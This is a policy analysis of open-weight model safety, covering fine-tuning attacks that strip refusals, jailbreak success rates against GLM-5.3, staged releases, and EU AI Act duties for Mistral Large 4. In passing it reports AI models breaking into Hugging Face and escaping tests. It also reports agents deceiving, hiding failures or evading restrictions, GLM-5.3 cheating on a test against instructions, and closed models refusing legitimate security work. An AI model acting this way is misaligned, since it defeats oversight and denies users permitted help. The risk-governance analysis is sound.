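Most research on lasting safeguards concerns methods that developers apply after the main training. These appeal to small developers because they don't require training a new model. But Casper and colleagues found that while inventors of such methods often report that their safeguards withstand further training on thousands of examples or more, even the best fail within several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The safeguards that last longer also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

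Part of the reason is that researchers test against the attack they had in mind. Many safeguards are meant to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour through fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a model usually knows a lot of harmful material already, so an attacker may not need to teach it anything. When they used well-known methods to get around refusals without fine-tuning, the share of successful attacks on three standard tests rose from under 10% to between 16% and 96%.

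Researchers also use different attacks and measures, which makes their results hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and offers a common set of tests, which it applies to 21 open models with nine kinds of attack. An earlier paper, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had already cautioned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend that developers allow for more uncertainty when estimating the remaining risk of an open model than of one behind a controlled online service.

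Developers seldom claim to use durable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) found none on xAI's Grok 1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

A small developer can use refusal training to protect against careless users and mistakes. But a model's refusal of dangerous requests is not enough to show that it is safe to publish, because an attacker can remove that training for very little money.

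### Testing in proportion to the model

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's study, and for most models it would be a waste of money. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should test open-weight models in proportion to their particular risks. Existing tests don't do this because their designers mostly had closed models in mind. The researchers reviewed 37 open model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one fulfilled all four approaches they checked for, and most fulfilled none.

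Tse and colleagues, whose framework is a joint product of Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, apply a similar idea by comparing a model with the best closed ones:

| Open model's capability | Recommended testing |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring |
| About equal to them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
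| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance |

They also call worst-case retraining tests a necessary step for open-weight release, which is hard to reconcile with simplified tests for weaker models. One possible solution is to match the effort to the model's capability. The developer of a weak model could run an attack that takes little compute, and the developer of a very capable one could attempt something closer to OpenAI's study.

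However, when models are ranked against the frontier, an open model drops into a lighter category as closed models improve, even though its dangerous abilities are just as useful to an attacker. Developers should therefore also check whether the model exceeds a fixed level, such as OpenAI's High threshold.

The AI Office has also held workshops on proportionality. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) draws on them and recommends asking how much a test reveals about a risk, given how people will get access to the model. By that standard, a refusal test is a poor way to assess deliberate misuse of an open model, even if the test is cheap, because an attacker won't use the version that refuses. The same test is reasonable for checking whether a customer-service chatbot still refuses harmful requests after fine-tuning.

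#### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded open models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six organisations mentioned selecting training data for safety, at least briefly. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with its model, and none mentioned training a model to resist tampering. The researchers stress that a developer may do such work without reporting it. Their survey stops in October 2025, so it doesn't cover how Amazon tested Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, or how Meta tested Muse Glimmer.

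Outsiders can do some of the missing testing, as SaferAI did with GLM-5.2. They don't need permission to test an open model, but unless the developer gives them early access, their results come too late to affect its release.

### What a small developer can afford

The main costs are computing and expert time. The figures in the table are based on $3 an hour for each chip and leave out salaries, so the real costs are higher.

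| Practice | Rough computing cost | Best option for a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test refusals before and after fine-tuning | A few dollars | Do it alone |
| Try one simple retraining attack on a model with 7 billion parameters | $100 | Do it alone with public tools |
| Filter 550 billion tokens of training data | $9,000 | Use a shared filter |
| Filter 15 trillion tokens | $240,000 | Inherit from the original model |
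| Run a worst-case study like OpenAI's | $1 million or more | Share or inherit |

O'Brien and colleagues needed about a day and a half on 80 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, to filter their training text. Apertus had about 27 times as much text, so filtering it in the same way would take about 79,000 chip-hours if the compute needed grows in line with the amount of text. Training Apertus took more than 4,000 chips for three months, or over eight million chip-hours, so filtering would have added about 1%.

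Filtering takes an even smaller share of compute for larger models, because it depends only on the amount of text, while training compute also grows with the number of parameters. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filter's language model used 0.83% of the training compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text, this would be about 0.08%. A developer with enough compute to train a large model therefore has enough to filter its data. It can also start from their published code, though it would need a new blocklist and new examples for subjects other than biology.

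OpenAI did not publish what it spent on its worst-case study, so the figure used here is the budget of the attacker it imagined. Preparing the tests may be harder for a small company than obtaining the computing power. For one of the biology tests, experts with doctorates wrote up laboratory protocols that nobody could find online, and OpenAI kept 52 of them. Another 12 experts then took the test to provide a human score. It makes little sense for each small developer to organise this. A non-profit such as SecureBio could maintain the tests and run them for many developers, preferably without publishing the questions, because models might otherwise learn the answers in training.

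A company that fine-tunes an existing model can rely on much of this work. If the original developer filtered its training data, the fine-tuned model will probably also lack the knowledge that was removed, unless the company adds it back. The company can also rely to some extent on the original developer's worst-case study. In its study, OpenAI spent heavily on making gpt-oss dangerous in biology and hacking, so a company that fine-tunes the model on 5,000 polite answers is very unlikely to make it more capable in those areas than OpenAI did.

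This reasoning would not cover a biotechnology firm that trains gpt-oss on a large private collection of laboratory data, because OpenAI had no such data. It also doesn't replace a company's own tests for accidental changes in behaviour. And it works only if the original developer has published a study to rely on, which most developers of open models have not done.

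## Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3

Safety tests are most useful while the developer can still hold the model back. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking skills, but withheld the weights for about two weeks while it did more safety work. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. In November Concordia AI and Z.ai published a joint framework for managing the risks of such models, which includes the GLM-5.3 release as one of its examples.

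### From partners to public weights

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company wanted to test the model and strengthen its safeguards before publishing the weights, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners were to evaluate it first in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service and customers of its online interface also had access before the weights came out. By 6 September, anyone could download the weights from Hugging Face.

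Z.ai writes on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding flaws, but it seems not to have expected how much better the model would also become at turning flaws into working attacks. The table gives Z.ai's own results. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations.

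| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding and confirming flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training the base model behind GLM-5.2, whose weights it had published in June, for longer and on more varied tasks. A well-funded attacker could have tried the same with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score at release was less than half of what further training could achieve, so anyone who relied on that score would have underestimated what the model could be trained to do.

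By launch day, researchers from two Chinese universities and several security firms, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, had tried GLM-5.3 on real software. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), which uses Z.ai's older name, reports that they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 projects. The software's owners can now fix them. But the exercise measured how well the model hacks, which is weak evidence of whether it refuses to hack for criminals. The Hugging Face page likewise lists 16 capability tests and no results for refusals, attempts to get around them, or retraining of the kind OpenAI tried on gpt-oss.

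Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is built into the weights. The company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, a restriction it can apply only on its own service. It acknowledged at launch that it would not be able to control how people used or changed the published model.

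The delay also did not apply to GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version whose weights Z.ai published under the MIT licence while the full model's were still pending. Flash may be much weaker at hacking, which would make the different treatment reasonable.

### What outsiders found

On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far, about four months behind leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These findings support Z.ai's claims about the model's skill fairly well.

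*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor and has a commercial interest in this result, but the security firm Irregular reached a similar result. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks and completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

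All these results came out after the weights. CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the launch, so Z.ai would have had to hold the weights back more than twice as long as it did to read it first. Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that outside testing can come sooner. Moonshot launched that model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the weights as not yet released, so a worse result could still have changed Moonshot's plans. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

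### Four dimensions and a lower threshold

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework applies only to open-weight models near the frontier, so most small developers fall outside it. Tse and colleagues adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab, which assumes a developer can restrict access, monitor use and undo a release. The general framework sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warnings. For open models, Tse and colleagues recommend using four dimensions to judge how close a model is to these lines.

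| Dimension | Question | Answer for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where do people run the model, and who oversees it? | Anywhere, mostly out of Z.ai's sight |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause harm? | Anyone from users with published tricks to teams as well equipped as Z.ai, as well as accidents |
| Enabling capability | What could a well-resourced actor get the model to do? | At least build working attacks on real software |
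| Societal resilience | How well can a society withstand the harm and recover? | Depends largely on how fast people fix their software |

The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth how much of it a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when

risk from environment, threats and capability > risk that society can absorb

This helps organise a judgement but is not a calculation, because none of the quantities has a unit. Tse and colleagues ask for a holistic assessment, so two careful developers could disagree about the same model.

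Under the framework, a model can also be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. This complicates open-weight releases, because the developer cannot choose who receives the model. A bank with a security team may fix a flaw within a day, while a small hospital may take months. A cautious developer would have to judge the model against the resilience of the least prepared places it is likely to reach, though the framework does not call for this.

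The argument for a lower capability threshold for open models follows from the first three dimensions. Filters, monitoring and account bans reduce a closed model's risk but not an open model's, and more people can modify an open model. The developer of an open model should therefore treat it as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability.

Suppose a closed model becomes too dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and an attacker could raise an open model's score by 15 points through fine-tuning. The open model should then count as too dangerous at 45, before any allowance for the lack of monitoring. But if the developer has already fine-tuned the model and measured the result, the score already includes the 15 points, and lowering the threshold by 15 would count them twice. The framework gives no figures for how much lower the threshold should be, and it would help to specify whether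 the developer should measure the model before or after fine-tuning.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Once a developer has assessed the risk that remains after its safeguards, it places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights, with documentation and a way to report problems |
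| Yellow | Tolerable only with measures by the developer and hosting platforms | Release in stages, approve users individually, or offer online access while it evaluates publication |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and assess the model again |

GLM-5.3 does not fit well in the green zone. A green model has to remain acceptable after someone removes its safeguards, and outsiders barely had to remove anything from GLM-5.3. In August Z.ai treated the model as yellow, limiting access and delaying the weights. By September the weights were available to everyone, as they would be for a green model. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of choosing a suitable channel but don't assign GLM-5.3 to a zone.

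A staged release can reasonably end in full publication if the risk falls during the earlier stages. The tests by Anthropic and Irregular suggest that Z.ai had not made the refusals durable. Z.ai's partners gave some software owners a head start, but two weeks is a short time to repair and distribute software, and other people will use the model on other programs.

Z.ai could fairly reply that attackers already had capable open models, which makes the added risk smaller than the scores alone suggest. But Kimi K3, one of the best of those models, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, against 54.4% for GLM-5.3. On the public evidence, GLM-5.3 was still a yellow model when Z.ai published the weights. It is harder to say whether it was a red one, because that depends on the general framework's cyber red lines, and Z.ai's model page does not compare the model with them.

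### Who decides

The framework is a set of recommendations with no regulator or penalties behind it, and it contains no pledge by Z.ai to follow it. The developer decides which zone its model belongs in and whether the model has crossed a red line. Tse and colleagues recommend an outside audit for models that exceed the best closed models, but GLM-5.3 exceeded those on only one of Z.ai's cyber tests, CyberGym.

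They also expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model, because some tolerate more risk than others. A company's decision about a closed model mainly affects its own product. But if five companies have equally capable models and four hold theirs back, the most risk-tolerant company can still make the capability public by releasing its weights.

#### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it, for instance by escaping a test environment or resisting shutdown. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. However, the red lines they borrow from the general framework do include loss of control.

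The record so far gives them some support. The best-known escapes involved closed models run by their own developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters found at least 20 studies of deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but no evidence that these agents had independently escaped their operators. But Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to. This was cheating on a test rather than escaping control, but it shows that the model does not reliably follow instructions.

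Still, the absence of evidence is weak support, because nobody monitors most copies of an open model. There is also reason to expect openness to matter. If a closed model starts behaving dangerously, its provider can shut it down for all customers at once, whereas each operator of a downloaded model has to notice the problem and act alone. Even if openness made no difference to this risk, a developer deciding whether to publish would need to know the model's total risk, including any risk it would also pose if closed.

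#### After publication

If a developer reclassifies a published model as red, the framework offers only "ecosystem-level responses". Hosting platforms can remove the files or restrict downloads. Researchers can look for altered versions by checking for hidden marks in the weights or inferring which model another came from, but people can defeat both methods with some effort. Developers can share warnings, and defenders can fix the software that the model is good at attacking.

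These measures would have come late for GLM-5.3 even soon after its release. On 6 September its Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the past month and linked to three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, which are compressed copies that need less memory. One company may download the files many times, so there may be fewer users than downloads, but it's safe to assume that the copies are widely spread.

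GLM-5.3's size makes its use somewhat easier to control. It has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 753 gigabytes at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. Many users will therefore rent access from a hosting company, which can screen requests and close accounts. A well-equipped criminal group or a government could avoid these controls by running the model on its own machines. Smaller open models are harder to control because almost anyone can run them at home.

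### Thinking Machines and a release without a fixed date

On 31 July, two weeks before GLM-5.3, the American start-up Thinking Machines proposed its own order of release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. A developer first gives a limited group online access, then opens a monitored service to the public, and may eventually publish the weights. Between the last two stages, it can offer a fine-tuning service, where customers train the model on their own data while the developer keeps the weights and can revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so the proposal suits its business, but the stage is useful anyway because it lets a developer see how people use fine-tuning while it can still stop them.

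Z.ai's release differs from Thinking Machines' approach mainly in what triggers the next stage. On launch day, before its safety assessments were complete, Z.ai announced that the weights would follow in about two weeks. Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supports it, and might never publish the weights. That is the better principle, but it is incomplete because the company doesn't specify what evidence would justify the next stage, what should halt the process or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without those details, a developer could call almost any schedule evidence-based.

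Both companies give defenders early access. Thinking Machines wants them to find and repair weaknesses before publication. It would also let vetted defenders fine-tune the model for their own tools and vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. Z.ai puts more emphasis on what defenders can do after publication. It argues that small security teams should not depend on a few closed providers, and it launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code for flaws, alongside GLM-5.3, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports.

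Z.ai can point to a good example of open weights helping defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models had stopped them from helping. Being able to run a model without asking permission helps defenders in a way that a partner programme would not. It also helps attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw.

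Thinking Machines did not stage its own main release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in mid-July that the full weights of its model Inkling were already available, while those of the smaller Inkling-Small would follow after testing. The company defends this on the grounds that neither model was at the frontier. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, and Thinking Machines also fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the two models added no material risk beyond that of models people could already download, though the proposal gives no scores. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, checked for loss-of-control behaviour such as scheming and sabotage, so a young company can evidently include that risk in its tests.

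Either approach is easier for a company that runs its own online service. A small developer that only uploads files cannot begin with a monitored stage. It could approve downloads individually or give a few testers early copies, but a recipient could pass the files on. Delaying publication is the part of a staged release that such a developer can manage.

### China's guidance on open-source models

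On 14 September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Tse and colleagues summarise what it asks of open-source developers and communities. They should work together on shared rules for disclosing risks, tell users which security responsibilities come with a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. (In one passage they call the document version 2.0 but cite version 3.0.)

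These points are described as recommendations and come from a standards committee, so the document is probably guidance rather than binding law. China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI are binding and apply to both open and closed models, but *Beyond the Binary* describes them as focused mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the dangers of very capable models.

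TC260's guidance is realistic for open weights because a developer can do everything the committee asks before release, and it would require little work. However, a week before version 3.0 came out, Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 listed no prohibited uses and no security responsibilities for users. The MIT licence that Z.ai chose for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash prohibits no uses.

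## Mistral and the duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's safety duties for the upper tier are binding, unlike the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai. Mistral, a Paris company much smaller than OpenAI or Google, probably reached that tier in October 2026 with its open-weight model Mistral Large 4.

Article 55 sets out these duties in a few lines. The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, is far more detailed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments on safety and security for providers of systemic-risk models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Mistral among 21 companies that have signed the whole Code.

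### Large 4's training compute

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral opened an online preview of the model on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company had trained the model for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips. Mistral says it used 3,800.

Mistral does not appear to have published a FLOP figure, but these numbers allow a rough estimate with the Commission's hardware method. Two months is about 5.2 million seconds. A chip of this generation can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and large training runs might achieve 30% of that:

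3,800 × (5.2 × 10^6) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Large 4 is probably above the 10^25 threshold, but an outsider can't be sure. It would be below the threshold only if the chips averaged less than about a fifth of their peak speed, which is possible because mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently. The other formula also gives some reason for doubt, since with 49 billion active parameters, Mistral would have needed about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25, more than twice as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.

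Mistral has withheld such details before. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, which covers the earlier model Medium 3, found that the company disclosed neither the model's training compute nor the size and sources of its training data. Mistral had not yet released a detailed technical report when it published Large 4's weights, according to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026). Neither a safety framework nor a safety report for the model appears to be public. Mistral may still have written both, because the Code requires signatories to give them to the AI Office but to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

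### Deciding whether to publish

A signatory first writes a safety framework that explains how the company will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept and who within it is responsible. The signatory must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It then reviews the framework at least once a year.

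For Large 4, the second deadline would have been 22 September, because offering a model through an online interface already places it on the market. The later release of the weights would have needed its own review. Under the Code, if a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier reasons for accepting the risk, it must redo the risk assessment before supplying the changed version. Mistral trained Large 4 for three more weeks after the preview and reports "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity. Publishing the weights also let anyone remove the safeguards. An assessment of the October preview alone would not have covered the extra training or the possibility of removing the safeguards.

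The signatory next identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Concordia AI and Z.ai left loss of control out of their list of risks for open models, but a signatory of the Code can't omit it. For each risk, the signatory describes how the harm could occur, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

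The tests must match the methods available to the people who might misuse the model. These are mostly clever prompts for a closed model but include fine-tuning for an open one, so a developer that plans to publish its weights needs something like OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 working days long enough for most tests and expect testers to have a doctorate or comparable experience.

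The signatory then compares the results with risk levels it has defined in advance. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory must also leave a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that people may later get around. It can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable and expects them to remain so.

The last condition is demanding for developers of open-weight models. The Code lists restricting or withdrawing a model as responses to an unacceptable risk, but neither affects copies that people already have. An open-weight developer therefore needs a wider safety margin than a closed one for the same measured capability.

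### Safeguards and secrecy

Safeguards must withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, holding back the weights at first, and filtering inputs and outputs, which works only for Mistral's online service. Mistral held the weights back for 23 days while security companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. This was a sensible version to test because it is closer to what an attacker could make from the weights.

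Mistral's published safety result is less informative. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on three standard tests, more than any other open model it measured. GLM-5.3 refused 87% in the same comparison but none of Irregular's offensive tasks, so a high score on these tests evidently doesn't show that a model will refuse realistic attack work. The score also doesn't show how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it.

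Mistral also has a commercial reason not to make Large 4 too cautious. It sells the model to defenders partly because closed models refuse legitimate security work. In a test where a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4's preview scored 82%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders need this skill, but attackers also start by reproducing a flaw.

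The cybersecurity commitment requires a signatory to protect the weights from theft, including by its own staff. It must at least plan for a group about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. For Large 4, this requirement mattered only during training and the preview.

A model is exempt from the start if it is less capable than one that people can already download, because stealing it would give the thief little. It is unclear whether Large 4 qualifies, because the Code has no method for comparing models that are each better at different things. Two Chinese open models beat Large 4 on a cybersecurity index that Mistral cites (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 57% to 51%), but Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding.

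### The model report and outside testers

The signatory must send the AI Office a model report covering all this by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, it explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test so that officials can judge the results. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends the main reasoning on time.

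The signatory must update the report whenever its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, even after it has published the weights and the files no longer change. A better fine-tuning attack or a serious incident with a similar model could undermine those reasons without any change to the signatory's own model. In the update, the signatory would tell the AI Office that its model is more dangerous than it had thought.

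The Code also requires developers to use independent testers before release and to give others free access to the model afterward. The testing requirement is as hard for an open developer as for a closed one, but the access requirement is easier for open developers, because Samwald and colleagues accept publishing the weights as one way to meet it. A closed provider has to arrange accounts or secure hardware and supply a version with as few safeguards as possible. Researchers who have the weights can make such a version themselves.

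### Monitoring and incidents

After release, signatories monitor how people use the model. For downloaded copies, which send no logs to the developer, the Code suggests methods such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse, or paying people who report flaws. These methods would probably reveal a popular version without safeguards, but not a criminal group that keeps its version private.

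Under the Code, this monitoring ends when the model is no longer available on the market. That makes sense for a closed model, because nobody can use it after its provider switches it off. But if Mistral deleted its download page, it could argue that its duty to monitor Large 4 had ended while thousands of copies were still running. The AI Office could reply that other sites still offer the files, or that the guidelines count use as part of a model's lifecycle.

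Incident reports have fixed deadlines, which depend on what the model directly or indirectly led to:

| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

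The reporting period begins when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. Suppose a gang uses an altered copy of Large 4 to break into a hospital's computers, and Mistral learns of this from a police report eight months later. Mistral would then have five days to report the breach, so it could meet the deadline even though the AI Office would hear from it at least eight months after the attack.

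The initial report covers basic facts such as the dates, victims and chain of events. Later reports must also analyse the cause, including the inputs that led the model to cause harm. In the hospital case, only the gang would have those inputs. The Code allows for this by having companies report to the best of their knowledge and note what is missing.

The Code is less clear about when such an incident would end. A signatory must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, which includes taking measures to reduce the related systemic risk. Mistral could publish a safer version and warn hospitals, but it could not take away the gang's copy. An open developer might therefore have to send updates indefinitely under a strict reading of the definition. The AI Office would presumably accept reasonable measures, but the Code should make this explicit.

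### Lighter rules and whether Mistral qualifies

The AI Act allows simpler compliance for small companies, and the Code extends this to small mid-caps. The Code contains three main kinds of relief, and only the first depends on company size.

| Ground for relief | What becomes lighter | Does it help Mistral with Large 4? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is an SME or small mid-cap | Less detail in the model report, simpler management structure, possible help from the AI Office | Probably not |
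| The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, an assessed one | No compulsory outside testers, free evaluator access, six-monthly report updates or public summary | Not for cyberattacks, perhaps for other risks |
| The company cannot find qualified outside testers | No outside testing before release | Unlikely |

An SME has fewer than 250 staff, and a small mid-cap fewer than 750. Franzen reports that Mistral's science team alone has about 300 people, so the company is too large to be an SME. A small mid-cap must also have either a turnover of at most €150 million or assets of at most €129 million. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and runs its own data centres, so its assets are almost certainly above the asset limit. It would therefore qualify as a small mid-cap only if it still had fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of at most €150 million, which seems unlikely.

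It would not gain much anyway. A large signatory assigns oversight of systemic risk to a board committee or an independent body, while a small one can assign it to a single board member. A large company also needs a senior manager for risk who is not responsible for developing products, and the Code does not repeat that condition for small ones. A small company must still assess every risk, test the model and report incidents on time. It may ask the AI Office for help with outside testing or monitoring, which the Office may provide.

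The relief for similar models can save much more work. A signatory needs a reference model that either went on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or has since passed a full assessment. For the risk in question, the new model must have no materially different route to harm, score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests, and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk.

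Large 4 fails the second condition for cyberattacks if Mistral compares it with earlier Mistral models, because Mistral describes Large 4 as its most capable model to date and stresses the model's cyber skills. Mistral could use another company's model as the reference, but it would need all the information required for a full assessment, and the weights alone don't provide that. DeepSeek's newest models also lack the required report unless DeepSeek has sent one to the AI Office without signing the Code.

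Mistral could benefit from this part of the Code later, when it builds the smaller, specialised models it plans to base on Large 4. If it has assessed Large 4 properly, it could use that model as their reference. The provision suits established companies with a series of models, because a newcomer has no assessed model of its own and must do the full work on its first one.

The third kind of relief requires an early search for outside testers, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the company can go ahead without them but must allow for the extra uncertainty. Mistral found several partners to test Large 4, although the Code counts only testers who are independent of the company and qualified to assess the particular risk.

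### Contesting systemic-risk status

Like Cursor, Mistral could argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced and so doesn't belong in the upper tier. Because notification often comes before training ends, a provider may have to rely on forecasts of test scores. The European Commission also advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it sends a draft decision, and the provider can see the file and respond before the decision becomes final.

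The standard rises as the most advanced models improve. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the compute threshold. On the estimate above, Large 4 exceeds it by about half, which helps Mistral. A blind comparison of code written by different models also helps Mistral, because people preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

Mistral's own publicity would give an official good reason to question the argument that Large 4 falls short of the most advanced models. When Mistral launched the preview, it wrote that Large 4 ranked among the top five models in the world on a cybersecurity index and surpassed leading closed models at locating objects in images. Mistral could answer that a few strong results don't make a model advanced overall, but one of these results is in cybersecurity, and cyberattacks are among the four risks that the Code requires developers to assess.

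Planned or existing safeguards don't count as grounds for leaving the upper tier, because they only manage the risk. Otherwise a company could promise a safeguard, leave the tier and no longer be legally required to maintain it. The rule makes even more sense for open weights, since people who download the model can remove its refusals. But filtering dangerous material out of the training data can make the model itself less capable, so a provider could reasonably present the resulting test scores as evidence of its capabilities.

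If the Commission accepts the provider's case, the safety duties end when the provider hears of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later. Six months after a designation, the provider can ask for a review, but only with new reasons.

If Mistral succeeded, it would no longer have the safety duties, but it would probably still have to write the two documents required as ordinary documentation. Cornelißen describes Large 4's licence as an adapted MIT licence that allows free use unless the user sells hosting of the model. That restriction probably rules out the open-source exemption.

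### Companies that have not signed

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. As of September 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the Commission's list of signatories either. xAI had signed only the safety chapter.

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties, but has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. This gives it more freedom but less certainty. Until August 2026, the Commission also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, a leniency that non-signatories did not get.

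It is often unclear whether the Chinese developers' models are in the upper tier. Kimi K2.5 appears to be below the compute threshold. GLM-5.3 might be in that tier because of its cyber skills, regardless of its compute. There appears to be no public record of whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai has notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model or named an EU representative. Notifications can be confidential, so the lack of a record is weak evidence that they haven't.

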